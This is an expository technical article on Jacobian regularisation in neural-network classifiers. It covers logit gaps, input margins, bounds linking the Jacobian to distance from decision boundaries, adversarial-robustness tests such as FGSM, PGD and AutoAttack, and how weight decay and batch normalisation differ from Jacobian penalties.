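# Jacobian regularisation and classification margins in neural networks, compared with weight-based regularisation

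## What are decision cells, margins and the input-output Jacobian?

Jacobian regularisation trains a neural network so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, and aims to stop small disturbances of an image, random or deliberate, from changing the predicted label. A more familiar way to make a network stable is to keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) small. The two methods are equivalent for a linear model but not for a deep network, and explaining why requires some geometry.

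A neural classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that most of the papers below use, the input is 784 pixel values and the output is ten logits. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive numbers that sum to one and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the prediction.

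### Cells, gaps and margins

Every possible MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A decision cell is a connected region of that space in which the classifier predicts one class, and a class can have several separate cells. Cells meet at decision boundaries, where the two highest logits are equal.

Two quantities measure how securely a point lies inside its cell. The logit gap is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it is measured in the same units as the scores. The input margin is the distance from a correctly classified point to the nearest decision boundary, measured in the units of the input (pixel brightness, for an image). *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the radius of the largest ball around the point that stays inside the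 region of the correct class. Many papers call either quantity the "margin", but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) names and defines them separately.

A small example shows how they differ. Take two inputs and two classes, and let the first class's logit exceed the second's by

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5.$$

At the point (3, 1), which belongs to the first class, the logit gap g is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The gradient of g is (3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5, so g can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance. The boundary, where g is zero, is therefore at least 8/5 = 1.6 away. The nearest boundary point, (2.04, −0.28), is exactly that far away, so the input margin is 1.6. The same reasoning applies to any linear two-class classifier, and *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) gives the general formula as the absolute score divided by the length of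 the weight vector.

Multiplying g by ten raises the gap at (3, 1) to 80 and the gradient length to 50, but the boundary does not move and the margin is still 1.6. A large gap alone therefore does not show that a point is far from the boundary, because the distance depends on the size of the gap relative to how fast it can shrink.

In a deep network that rate varies from place to place, and computing the exact input margin is intractable in general. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the margin by searching for the smallest change to each image that altered the network's prediction. They used networks already trained to resist such changes and the 10,000 test images of each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. The gap tracked the margin well in most of these networks, with correlations as high as 0.86, but only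 weakly in two. One therefore has to check a robust network before using the gap in place of the margin. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the comparison may be of little use for networks with no robustness training, because all the points lie close to a boundary.

### The Jacobian and its size

The gradient in the example is a single vector, the same at every point. A deep network has many logits, and their gradients depend on the input. The input-output Jacobian J(x) collects them in a matrix: the entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit c with respect to input component i,

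$$J_{ci}(x) = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For MNIST, the Jacobian J has 10 rows and 784 columns. When a small change ε is added to the input, the logits move from z(x) to approximately z(x) + J(x)ε, with an error of order ε² (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*). The gradient of the gap between two classes' logits is the difference between their rows of J. If the two logits in the example are g/2 and −g/2, the rows are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), and their difference is (3, 4) again.

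Two measures of the size of J matter here. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector, so it describes the worst direction in which to disturb the input. They satisfy

$$\|J\|_2 \le \|J\|_F \le \sqrt{r}\,\|J\|_2,$$

where the subscript 2 marks the spectral norm, F the Frobenius norm, and r is the rank of J, which cannot exceed the number of classes. In the two-row example both norms equal √12.5, about 3.54, because the rows are parallel and all the sensitivity lies along one direction. At the other extreme, Sokolić and colleagues consider a square matrix with M rows of length one at right angles to each other. Its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is √M. With ten classes the two norms can differ by a factor of about 3.2 at most, with a thousand classes by about 32.

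By the left-hand inequality, a small Frobenius norm guarantees a small spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is much easier to handle in training. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, treat the spectral norm as infeasible to compute directly and use the Frobenius norm as a proxy. They warn that penalties within a constant factor of each other can still lead to very different trained networks.

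The spectral norm of J at a point is also a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how far the outputs can move per unit of input movement over a whole region. J(x) describes only the immediate surroundings of x, and the nearest boundary may lie well beyond them, so any guarantee about the margin has to involve the Jacobian at other points too.

### What training does to the gap

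Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−gap)), which is about 0.0003 at the point (3, 1). Doubling both logits cuts it to about 0.0000001 without moving the boundary. For a correctly classified point, cross-entropy can therefore keep falling as the logits grow, even if the margin does not increase.

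Regularisation is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others, usually to improve results on unseen data. An L2 penalty adds to the loss a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and for plain gradient descent it is equivalent to an L2 penalty. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread over each batch of training examples. It was designed to speed up training, and it often improves accuracy on new data as well.

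The Jacobian penalty leaves the weights alone and acts on the function they compute. In the form that Hoffman and colleagues use, the training objective is

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\text{average of } \|J(x)\|_F^2 \text{ over the training batch},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scaling up the logits no longer comes free, since doubling them quadruples the penalty. The network has to find its gap with as little sensitivity to the input as it can manage, and the ratio of gap to sensitivity is what set the margin in the linear example.

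### Adversarial perturbations and the tests that use them

Margins drew wide attention because they turned out to be tiny in ordinary networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change too slight for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could cause an error in another network trained on different data. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that looks the same after the change, but that the network no longer classifies as a panda.

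Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can change its classification. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m. An adversary who shifts each pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise has a much smaller effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. A network can therefore withstand a good deal of noise and still have a small input margin.

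To test robustness, researchers fix a size limit and look for a perturbation within it that changes the prediction. They usually measure size by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any one pixel. In the linear example, the margin is 1.6 in Euclidean distance but 8/7, about 1.14, when measured by the largest change to either coordinate. Robust accuracy is the share of test points that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and size limit. If the attack always found a perturbation that changed the prediction when one existed, robust accuracy would equal the share of points that the classifier gets right and whose input margin exceeds the limit.

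Five tests recur in the later experiments:

- White noise: add an independent random number to every pixel.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues: move every pixel by ε, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent: take many small steps that raise the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.
- Carlini-Wagner, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016): search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, with an objective built from the logits.
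- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*: run two automated variants of PGD and two other attacks, and count a point as robust only if all four fail.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial attacks to bound the input margin from above, since a successful attack shows that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the margin, because a better attack might have succeeded. Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for nearly all of them, by more than 10% for 13 models.

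One of the failures they describe comes from confusing gap with margin. When the logits are very large, the softmax probability of the predicted class is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model had looked robust because its gaps were huge. Dividing all its logits by a constant made the attack effective again without changing any of the model's decisions.

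### From double backpropagation to the present penalty

Jacobian regularisation predates adversarial examples and began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training objective, so that small changes in the input would produce small changes in the output. They named the method double backpropagation. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported significant improvements across several architectures and test sets, and noted that the method also produced smaller weights.

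Drucker and Le Cun penalised the derivative of the loss with respect to the input (a loss-gradient penalty). They had to derive their gradients by hand and their hardware was slow, which limited them to networks with two hidden layers. Varga and colleagues later showed that, with cross-entropy, this derivative equals the transpose of J multiplied by the vector of prediction errors (the softmax probabilities minus the correct answer). The loss-gradient penalty is therefore close to zero wherever the network is confident and right, while a penalty on J itself still applies there.

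*Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) applied a squared Frobenius penalty to the Jacobian of an autoencoder's encoding half. An autoencoder is a network trained without labels to encode its input as an internal representation and then reconstruct the input from it. An MNIST classifier that started from the resulting features reached a test error of 1.14%, against 1.68% when the autoencoder had used weight decay. The paper presented the penalty as a way to learn stable features and did not discuss decision boundaries in its argument.

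In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) used a Jacobian penalty to defend against adversarial examples. They judged that penalising the full input-output Jacobian would take too much computation, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. On MNIST, their attack, which had no fixed size limit, still succeeded against every network, but it needed larger perturbations. For their smallest network, the average distortion rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error on clean images rose from 1.8% to 2.3%.

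Sokolić and colleagues supplied the missing theory by deriving a lower bound on the input margin in terms of the Jacobian's spectral norm. They also trained with the full Jacobian of the softmax output, but the computation grew with the number of classes, so they used a layer-wise version for larger problems. Varga and colleagues used the Jacobian of the logits and replaced the full matrix with a random projection, which takes far less computation. Varga's group had developed gradient penalties independently and learned only afterwards how many others had done the same since 1991.

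Hoffman and colleagues used the same projection, analysed its error, and tested the penalty against noise and attacks. They also included pictures of decision cells to show how the penalty affects the boundaries. The rest of the comparison with weight penalties mostly concerns their version. Work on layer-wise penalties continues, and *DREG* (2026) proposes one that combines the size of each layer's weights with the slope, at the current input, of its activation function, the nonlinear step that follows the weights.

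## How does the Jacobian limit the distance to the decision boundary?

The vector of logits at an input x is f(x). The first-order expansion, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)ε, is reliable only close to x, so a bound on the margin has to account for how the logits change all the way from x to the boundary.

### Following the logits to the boundary

Sokolić and colleagues do this with an integral. Suppose the input moves in a straight line from x to another point x′. Each short step changes the logits by the Jacobian at that place times the step, and adding up the steps gives

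$$f(x') - f(x) = \left[\int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\right](x'-x).$$

The matrix in brackets is the average of J along the segment. The equation has the same form as the first-order expansion but has no error term.

Now let y be the correct class of x. For every other class j, let g_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x) be the lead of y over j. The logit gap g(x) is the smallest of these leads. Let x* be the nearest boundary point and m its distance from x, which is the input margin. At x* some class j has drawn level with y, so the lead g_j has fallen from g_j(x) to zero over a distance m. It cannot fall faster than the length of its gradient allows, hence

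$$g_j(x) \le m \cdot \max_{\|x'-x\|\le m} \|\nabla g_j(x')\|.$$

The gradient of g_j is row y of J minus row j. In matrix form it is the transpose of J times e_y − e_j, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The vector e_y − e_j contains one 1 and one −1, so its length is √2, and J can stretch it by at most the spectral norm. The gradient is therefore no longer than √2 times the spectral norm of J. Since the gap is no larger than the lead g_j(x),

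$$m \ge \frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le m}\|J(x')\|_2}.$$

If the gap is 3 and the Jacobian's spectral norm never exceeds 1.5 within the margin radius, the margin is at least 3/(1.5√2), about 1.41. For the two-input classifier, the bound is 8/(√2 · √12.5) = 1.6, which equals the true margin.

The margin m appears on both sides of this inequality, so the size of the ball to search isn't known in advance. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, fix a radius R first. If the spectral norm is at most L everywhere within R of x, the margin is at least the smaller of R and g(x)/(√2L). In the example, a limit of 1.5 guarantees a margin of at least 1.41 if it holds out to distance 2, but only at least 1 if it holds no further than distance 1.

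This is essentially Theorem 4 of Sokolić and colleagues, with a different constant. They multiply the gap by √2 and divide by the largest spectral norm. Their proof treats the vector √2(e_i − e_j) as having length 1, but its length is 2, so the printed bound is too large by a factor of 2. For the two-input classifier it would give 3.2, twice the real distance. They also assume that the nearest boundary is the one shared with the runner-up class. This is not always true, and the derivation above does not require it. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the bound with √2 in the denominator, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reaches the same constant with the same argument. The error does not affect the case for a Jacobian penalty, but it matters for certifying a particular input.

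### Using the score differences directly

The step from the gradient of each lead to the norm of J throws information away. Hein and Andriushchenko leave it out, and their theorem is sharper:

$$m \ge \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\|\nabla g_j(x')\|}\right\}.$$

The bound is exact for linear classifiers with any number of classes. It also holds for other measures of distance, if the gradient's length is measured in the matching way. When distance means the largest change to any one pixel, the matching length is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The 8/7 for the two-input classifier was calculated this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same ratio, with a local Lipschitz constant for each score difference.

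Treating each competing class separately matters because the class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds class A's by 3 and class B's by 4, and each unit of distance can shrink the gap with A by at most 1 and the gap with B by at most 4. Then the boundary with A is at least 3 units away, but the boundary with B may be only 1 unit away.

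Sensitivity that all the logits share also has no effect on the sharper bound. Adding 10x₁ to both logits of the two-input classifier changes no decisions and leaves the difference between the rows of J at (3, 4), so the sharper bound stays at 1.6. But the rows become (11.5, 2) and (8.5, −2), which raises the spectral norm from 3.5 to 14.3 and lowers the bound based on it to 0.40.

Both bounds are tighter because they depend only on the network's behaviour near x. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space would reflect only the transitions. In their networks with one hidden layer, local constants gave guarantees up to about eight times larger than global ones did.

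Even a local bound is somewhat loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared it with the smallest perturbations found by the DeepFool attack. The perturbations were about 1.8 times as large as the bound in an ordinary network and more than 2.4 times as large in an adversarially trained one. In a network they trained to have a large guaranteed margin, the ratio was only 1.15. These ratios are estimates, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations and a more thorough search might find larger gradients.

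### From the theorem to the penalty

The theorem uses the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in a ball around one input. In practice, people penalise the squared Frobenius norm, computed only at the training inputs and averaged over them. Each of these differences weakens the penalty's connection to the margin.

Sokolić and colleagues first write the penalty with the spectral norm, then replace that norm because differentiating it requires a singular value decomposition for every input. The replacement still limits the spectral norm, but it also penalises directions in which the network is already insensitive enough. Researchers are still studying which norm to use, and *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares penalties on four norms of J.

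The Frobenius norm also includes the shared sensitivity that the sharper bound ignores. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed a penalty without it, which they call cross-Lipschitz regularisation. It sums the squared length of the difference between every pair of rows of J. With K classes, and J_c for row c,

$$\sum_{c,k}\|J_c - J_k\|^2 = 2K\,\|J\|_F^2 - 2\,\Big\|\sum_c J_c\Big\|^2.$$

The two penalties are therefore proportional whenever the rows sum to zero. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the cross-entropy, so a flexible network can lower its Jacobian penalty by removing the part that all its logits share, without changing the loss. For such a network, the two penalties may differ little in practice.

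Averaging is more of a problem. Squaring the norm penalises large Jacobians heavily, but a small average still doesn't guarantee a small norm at any particular point. Suppose 999 of a thousand training points have a Jacobian of norm 1 and one has a Jacobian of norm 20. The average squared norm is about 1.4, only slightly above the 1 it would be without the outlier, yet the bound at the outlier is twenty times weaker than at a point with the same gap and a norm of 1.

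The most serious loss comes from looking only at the training inputs. Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that the margin radius is unknown and offer the penalty as a practical substitute for a condition on the whole neighbourhood. In one experiment, they trained networks of different depths and widths on 5,000 MNIST images, normalising the weights but adding no Jacobian penalty. In deeper networks, the Jacobian's largest spectral norm was lower across the training images but higher across the test images. Part of the fall may reflect their use of softmax outputs, whose derivatives approach zero when one class has a probability near 1. The rise on test images still shows that small Jacobians at the training images do not imply small ones elsewhere.

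### Flat pieces and curved surfaces

How well J at one point describes the network's behaviour nearby depends on the activation function. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry et al., 2026) describes such a network as dividing the input space into flat-sided tiles, with J constant inside each tile.

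A penalty at a training point therefore controls J throughout that point's tile. If the nearest decision boundary of the tile's linear function lies inside the tile, the distance to it is the exact input margin. Otherwise, the decision is only guaranteed to stay the same up to the tile's edge. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses the smaller of the distances to the boundary and to the edge as its guarantee, and trains the network to increase both.

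Beyond the edge, J can jump to an unrelated value. Consider a network with one input whose logit gap is

$$g(x) = 3 - 0.1x - 29.9\,\max(0,\ x - 0.5).$$

At a training point x = 0 the gap is 3 and the slope is −0.1, so the linear estimate puts the boundary 30 units away. At x = 0.5 the slope changes to −30, and the gap reaches zero just before x = 0.6. A penalty at x = 0 would be nearly zero and would not penalise the steep part. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, with R set to 0.5, correctly guarantees a margin of 0.5, but computing it requires knowing where the linear region ends.

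With a smooth activation function J has no jumps, but it can still change quickly. Suppose J can change by at most H, in spectral norm, per unit of distance. Adding up the largest possible change along the way to the boundary gives

$$g(x) \le \sqrt{2}\left(\|J(x)\|_2\, m + \tfrac{1}{2}Hm^2\right),$$

from which one can solve for the smallest possible m. For a gap of 3 and a norm of 1.5 at x, the guaranteed margin is 1.41 if H is zero, 1.05 if H is 1, and 0.52 if H is 10. A small Jacobian at the training point is therefore worth much more if the function is not strongly curved, and the Jacobian penalty does not directly limit curvature. A ReLU network is the extreme case, with no curvature inside the tiles and all of the change concentrated at their edges.

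Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, tested how well the gap and gradients at a point predict its robustness. They used only these to estimate what percentage of images would survive an attack of a given size, then ran the attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, they predicted 55.0% and observed about 56%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 of the range, they predicted 56.7% and observed 95%. They call the second prediction a good ballpark figure, which seems generous. In these tests, the linear estimate was accurate for the small changes but too pessimistic for the large ones, the opposite of the error in the kinked example.

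### Shrinking the logits

Even if the theorem and the penalty matched perfectly, a smaller Jacobian would not prove that the decision cells had grown. As the two-input classifier showed, rescaling the logits does not move any decision boundary. Halving all the logits halves both J and the gap, so the bound stays the same. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the same observation to explain why multiplying its logits by a constant cannot affect its certificates.

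A proof in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) implies that the size of the Jacobian J alone does not constrain the shape of the decision cells. For any decision boundary, however ragged, a classifier can give each input's predicted class a score equal to the input's distance to the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. This classifier has the same decision cells as the original, and its score differences never change by more than 1 per unit of distance. Multiplying its scores by 0.01 reduces that limit to 0.01, so a classifier with ragged cells can have tiny Jacobians.

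Hoffman and colleagues reason that predictions vary less under the penalty and that decision cells therefore enlarge on average. This conclusion also requires that the gap not shrink as fast as the Jacobian.

Cross-entropy partly justifies this premise, because it rises as the gap falls. The two-input classifier illustrates how strongly cross-entropy keeps the gap from shrinking. Suppose training minimises cross-entropy plus the Jacobian penalty at the point (3, 1), changing only the overall scale of the logits and keeping the boundary fixed. The original gap was 8 and the Frobenius norm was 3.54.

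| Penalty strength λ | Logit gap | Frobenius norm of J | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.68 | 2.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.53 | 1.6 |

Without the penalty, the best gap would be infinite. *Neural Expansion* (2026) cites a proof by Lyu and Li that a smoothed version of the gap keeps growing under gradient descent in homogeneous networks. The penalty makes the best gap finite, much as a direct penalty on the size of the logits does in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Cross-entropy keeps the gap from falling to zero. Between these limits, a stronger penalty causes a good deal of plain shrinkage. In the table, the norm of J falls by three quarters while the margin does not change.

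Jacobian regularisation needs the softmax to have a fixed scale. Hoffman and colleagues note that the softmax may divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which they set to 1. If training could also adjust the temperature, it could shrink the logits and the temperature by the same factor, sending the penalty towards zero without changing any probability.

Sokolić and colleagues penalised the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. This penalty has the opposite weakness, because larger logits reduce it at points that are already classified correctly. At (3, 1), the gradient of the correct class's probability has a length of about 0.0017. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces that length to about 10⁻³³, again without moving the boundary.

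The rescaling objection does not make the penalty on the logits pointless. Let ρ be the gap at a training point divided by the Frobenius norm of J there. For a two-class network, the objective at that point is

$$\log(1 + e^{-g}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{g^2}{\rho^2}.$$

For any fixed ρ, training can reach the best gap by rescaling. After that, it can lower the objective further only by raising ρ, which means finding a function with a larger gap for the same sensitivity. Cross-entropy alone does not depend on ρ, so it gives no such incentive. The penalty therefore favours a larger ratio of gap to Jacobian at the training points, but all the points share one network and one overall scale, so the ratio may rise at some points and fall at others. Whether the boundary then moves farther from the training points depends on the Jacobian between those points and the boundary, and has to be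 tested experimentally.

### Measuring and training the ratio

Shafahi and colleagues found that gradients can shrink in trained networks without the networks becoming more robust. They used label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class below 100% and so discourages large gaps between class scores. On MNIST, it made the gradients of the score differences smaller, which would suggest greater robustness if measured alone. But the gap also shrank sharply, and robustness fell very slightly.

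Adversarial training also reduced both the gradients and the gap on MNIST, but it reduced the gradients far more, and robustness rose. Label smoothing became effective when Shafahi and colleagues added random noise to the training images. They suggest that noise extends a regulariser's effect to inputs that lie near the training images but do not look like them, and in their tests heavier noise extended it further.

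A report that a penalty lowered the Jacobian norm should therefore also state how the gap changed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, warns that without training for a large gap, these networks produce certificates that are correct but close to zero. According to the formula in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), guaranteeing a radius c requires a gap of at least √2·c times the Lipschitz constant. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add that amount to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss, so the correct class's logit has to exceed the others by enough to guarantee the whole radius.

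The direction of the Jacobian's rows also affects the ratio. Walker and colleagues consider the linear function Jz + b that matches the network at x, where b is a vector of constant offsets. They limit the difference between two classes' offsets to at most β times the length of the difference between their rows. This excludes constant functions, which have a zero Jacobian and never change their prediction. Under this limit, the estimated distance to the boundary cannot exceed the length of x plus β, whatever the overall size of J. The estimate reaches that value only if the difference between the rows points along x.

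Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, put the ratio itself into the loss. They start from the distance to the boundary between the correct class and each rival, which is intractable, and replace the logits with their linear approximation at x. The estimated distance is then g_j(x) divided by the length of its gradient, and the loss for one rival is

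$$\max\left\{0,\ \gamma - \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|}\right\},$$

where γ is the margin that the user asks for. A point with an estimated distance above γ adds nothing. A correctly classified point that falls short adds the shortfall, and a misclassified point adds γ plus its estimated distance from the boundary it has to cross. The full loss takes either the sum or the maximum over rivals. Halving all the logits leaves the ratio, and so the loss, exactly as it was.

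Elsayed and colleagues' implementation departs from the formula by treating the denominator as a constant when computing each weight update, because differentiating the length of a gradient takes a lot of memory. They recalculate the denominator at the next step. Each update therefore includes a term that raises the gap but none that lowers the gradient. On MNIST, they also trained with the full derivative and found little difference in accuracy. They added some cross-entropy to speed up training, which made the total loss depend on the scale of the logits.

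Training for a large margin took 20% to 60% longer than training with cross-entropy alone. On ImageNet, both methods reached 78% accuracy on clean images. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.1, the network trained for a large margin was 44% accurate, compared with 33% for the ordinary one. FGSM is a weak test because it takes only one step. Elsayed and colleagues also got their best results by applying the loss to hidden layers as well as the input, so the gains don't show the effect of the input ratio alone.

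Using the ratio removes the problem of scale, but the gradient is still evaluated at the training point and may change nearby. In the kinked example, the estimated distance is 30, so with γ set to 1 the loss would be zero, although the boundary is less than 0.6 away.

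## Why is penalising the weights different from penalising the Jacobian?

A linear classifier computes its logits as Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets. Differentiating with respect to x leaves W, so J is the weight matrix itself and is the same at every input. The squared Frobenius norm of J is then the sum of the squared weights. As Hoffman and colleagues point out, the Jacobian penalty reduces to an L2 penalty in this case. (The offsets do not appear in J, so the match is exact only if the L2 penalty leaves them out.)

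The support vector machine, a classic linear classifier, shows why small weights then mean a wide margin. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, it finds the shortest weight vector w that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Once the required score is fixed, shrinking all the scores no longer helps. A point with a score of exactly 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

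Suppose the training set contains only (3, 1) from the first class and (0, −3) from the second. The boundary of the earlier two-input classifier, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, is 1.6 from the first point and 3.4 from the second. With this boundary, w must have a length of at least 0.625 for the score to be at least 1 at both points. Moving the boundary to 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0.5 puts it 2.5 from each point, and a length of 0.4 is then enough.

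### Two layers

The two penalties are no longer equivalent once the network has a second layer. A single ReLU unit with input weight w and output weight a computes a·relu(wx). Both (w, a) = (10, 0.1) and (w, a) = (1, 1) give an output of x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The two settings have the same Jacobian and would put any decision boundary in the same place, but the sum of squared weights is 100.01 for the first and 2 for the second.

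Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, note that one can multiply the incoming weights of any unit in a two-layer ReLU network by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number without changing the network's function. An L2 penalty favours rescalings with a smaller weight norm, so it can reduce the norm a long way while leaving the function, and therefore its Jacobian, unchanged.

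The L2 penalty still restrains the function's slope. The smallest possible penalty for a unit with slope s is 2s, reached when both its weights are √s, so a steeper unit has a larger minimum penalty. But L2 regularisation adds up the units' penalties separately, whether or not the units are active at the same inputs.

The networks relu(x) + relu(x) and relu(x) − relu(−x) each have four weights of size 1, so the squared weights of each sum to 4. In the first, both units are active for positive x, where the slope is 2, and neither is active for negative x, where the slope is 0. In the second, only one unit is active at a time, and the slope is 1 everywhere. If half the training inputs are positive and half negative, the average squared slope is 2 for the first network and 1 for the second. The Jacobian penalty is therefore lower for the second network, although the L2 penalty is the same for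 both.

The same thing happens in larger networks. J at a given input is the sum of the contributions from the units active there, and its size depends on whether those contributions reinforce or cancel. The weight norm does not reflect this, although limiting each layer's weights does bound the size of J.

### Batch normalisation

When batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights doesn't change the normalised result, because the layer's signals and the standard deviation that divides them both double. Weight decay can therefore shrink the layer's weights indefinitely without changing the network's function, its Jacobian or any margin.

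Weight decay nevertheless improves the accuracy of these networks. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet32, an image classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-100 using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Weight decay raised its test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%.

They tested an explanation that Twan van Laarhoven had proposed in 2017. Only the direction of the layer's weight vector matters, so the effect of a training step depends on how far it turns the vector. If the vector is twice as long, the gradient of the loss is half as large, and a step of any given length turns the vector half as far, so each update turns it a quarter as much. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to the nominal learning rate divided by the squared length of the weights. Weight decay keeps the weights short, which keeps the effective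 rate high and makes training noisier. Earlier research had found that this noise acts as a regulariser.

The measurements fitted this account. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate in the first layer of ResNet32 fell by a factor of ten during the first 50 passes through the training data. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant until the next scheduled cut in the learning rate.

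Zhang and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether the learning rate explained the gain in accuracy. In one, they applied weight decay to the final layer only, to the other layers only, to all layers or to none. Only the final layer lacked batch normalisation, so weight decay could directly constrain the function only there. Yet decay on that layer made little difference, and most of the gain came from decay on the other layers.

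In the other experiment, they trained a network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had at the same stage in a network trained with weight decay. The rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and matches the two networks' effective learning rates. It recovered almost all of the gain from weight decay, and adding weight decay to the final layer recovered the rest.

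This is good evidence that in networks with batch normalisation, weight decay works mainly by changing how training proceeds. A Jacobian penalty cannot work this way. Rescaling a normalised layer does not change the Jacobian, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the function the network computes.

### When weight decay does shrink the Jacobian

Without batch normalisation, the two penalties are much closer in their effects. Zhang and colleagues measured the squared Frobenius norm of J at the end of training in two image classifiers, using SGD and an optimiser called K-FAC:

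| Network | Optimiser | Without weight decay | With weight decay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SGD | 564 | 142 | 4-fold |
| VGG16 | K-FAC | 498 | 51 | 10-fold |
| ResNet32 | SGD | 2765 | 1074 | 2.6-fold |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 2115 | 64 | 33-fold |

Hoffman and colleagues also found that an L2 penalty lowered the norm of J in a small MNIST network, though by less than the Jacobian penalty did.

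Theory partly explains the large reductions under K-FAC. K-FAC multiplies each update by the inverse of a matrix G, which estimates how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs. It does this to the gradient of an L2 penalty as well as that of the loss, but not to weight decay, so an L2 penalty and weight decay are no longer equivalent. Weight decay instead acts approximately like a penalty on θᵀGθ, where θ is the vector of all the weights.

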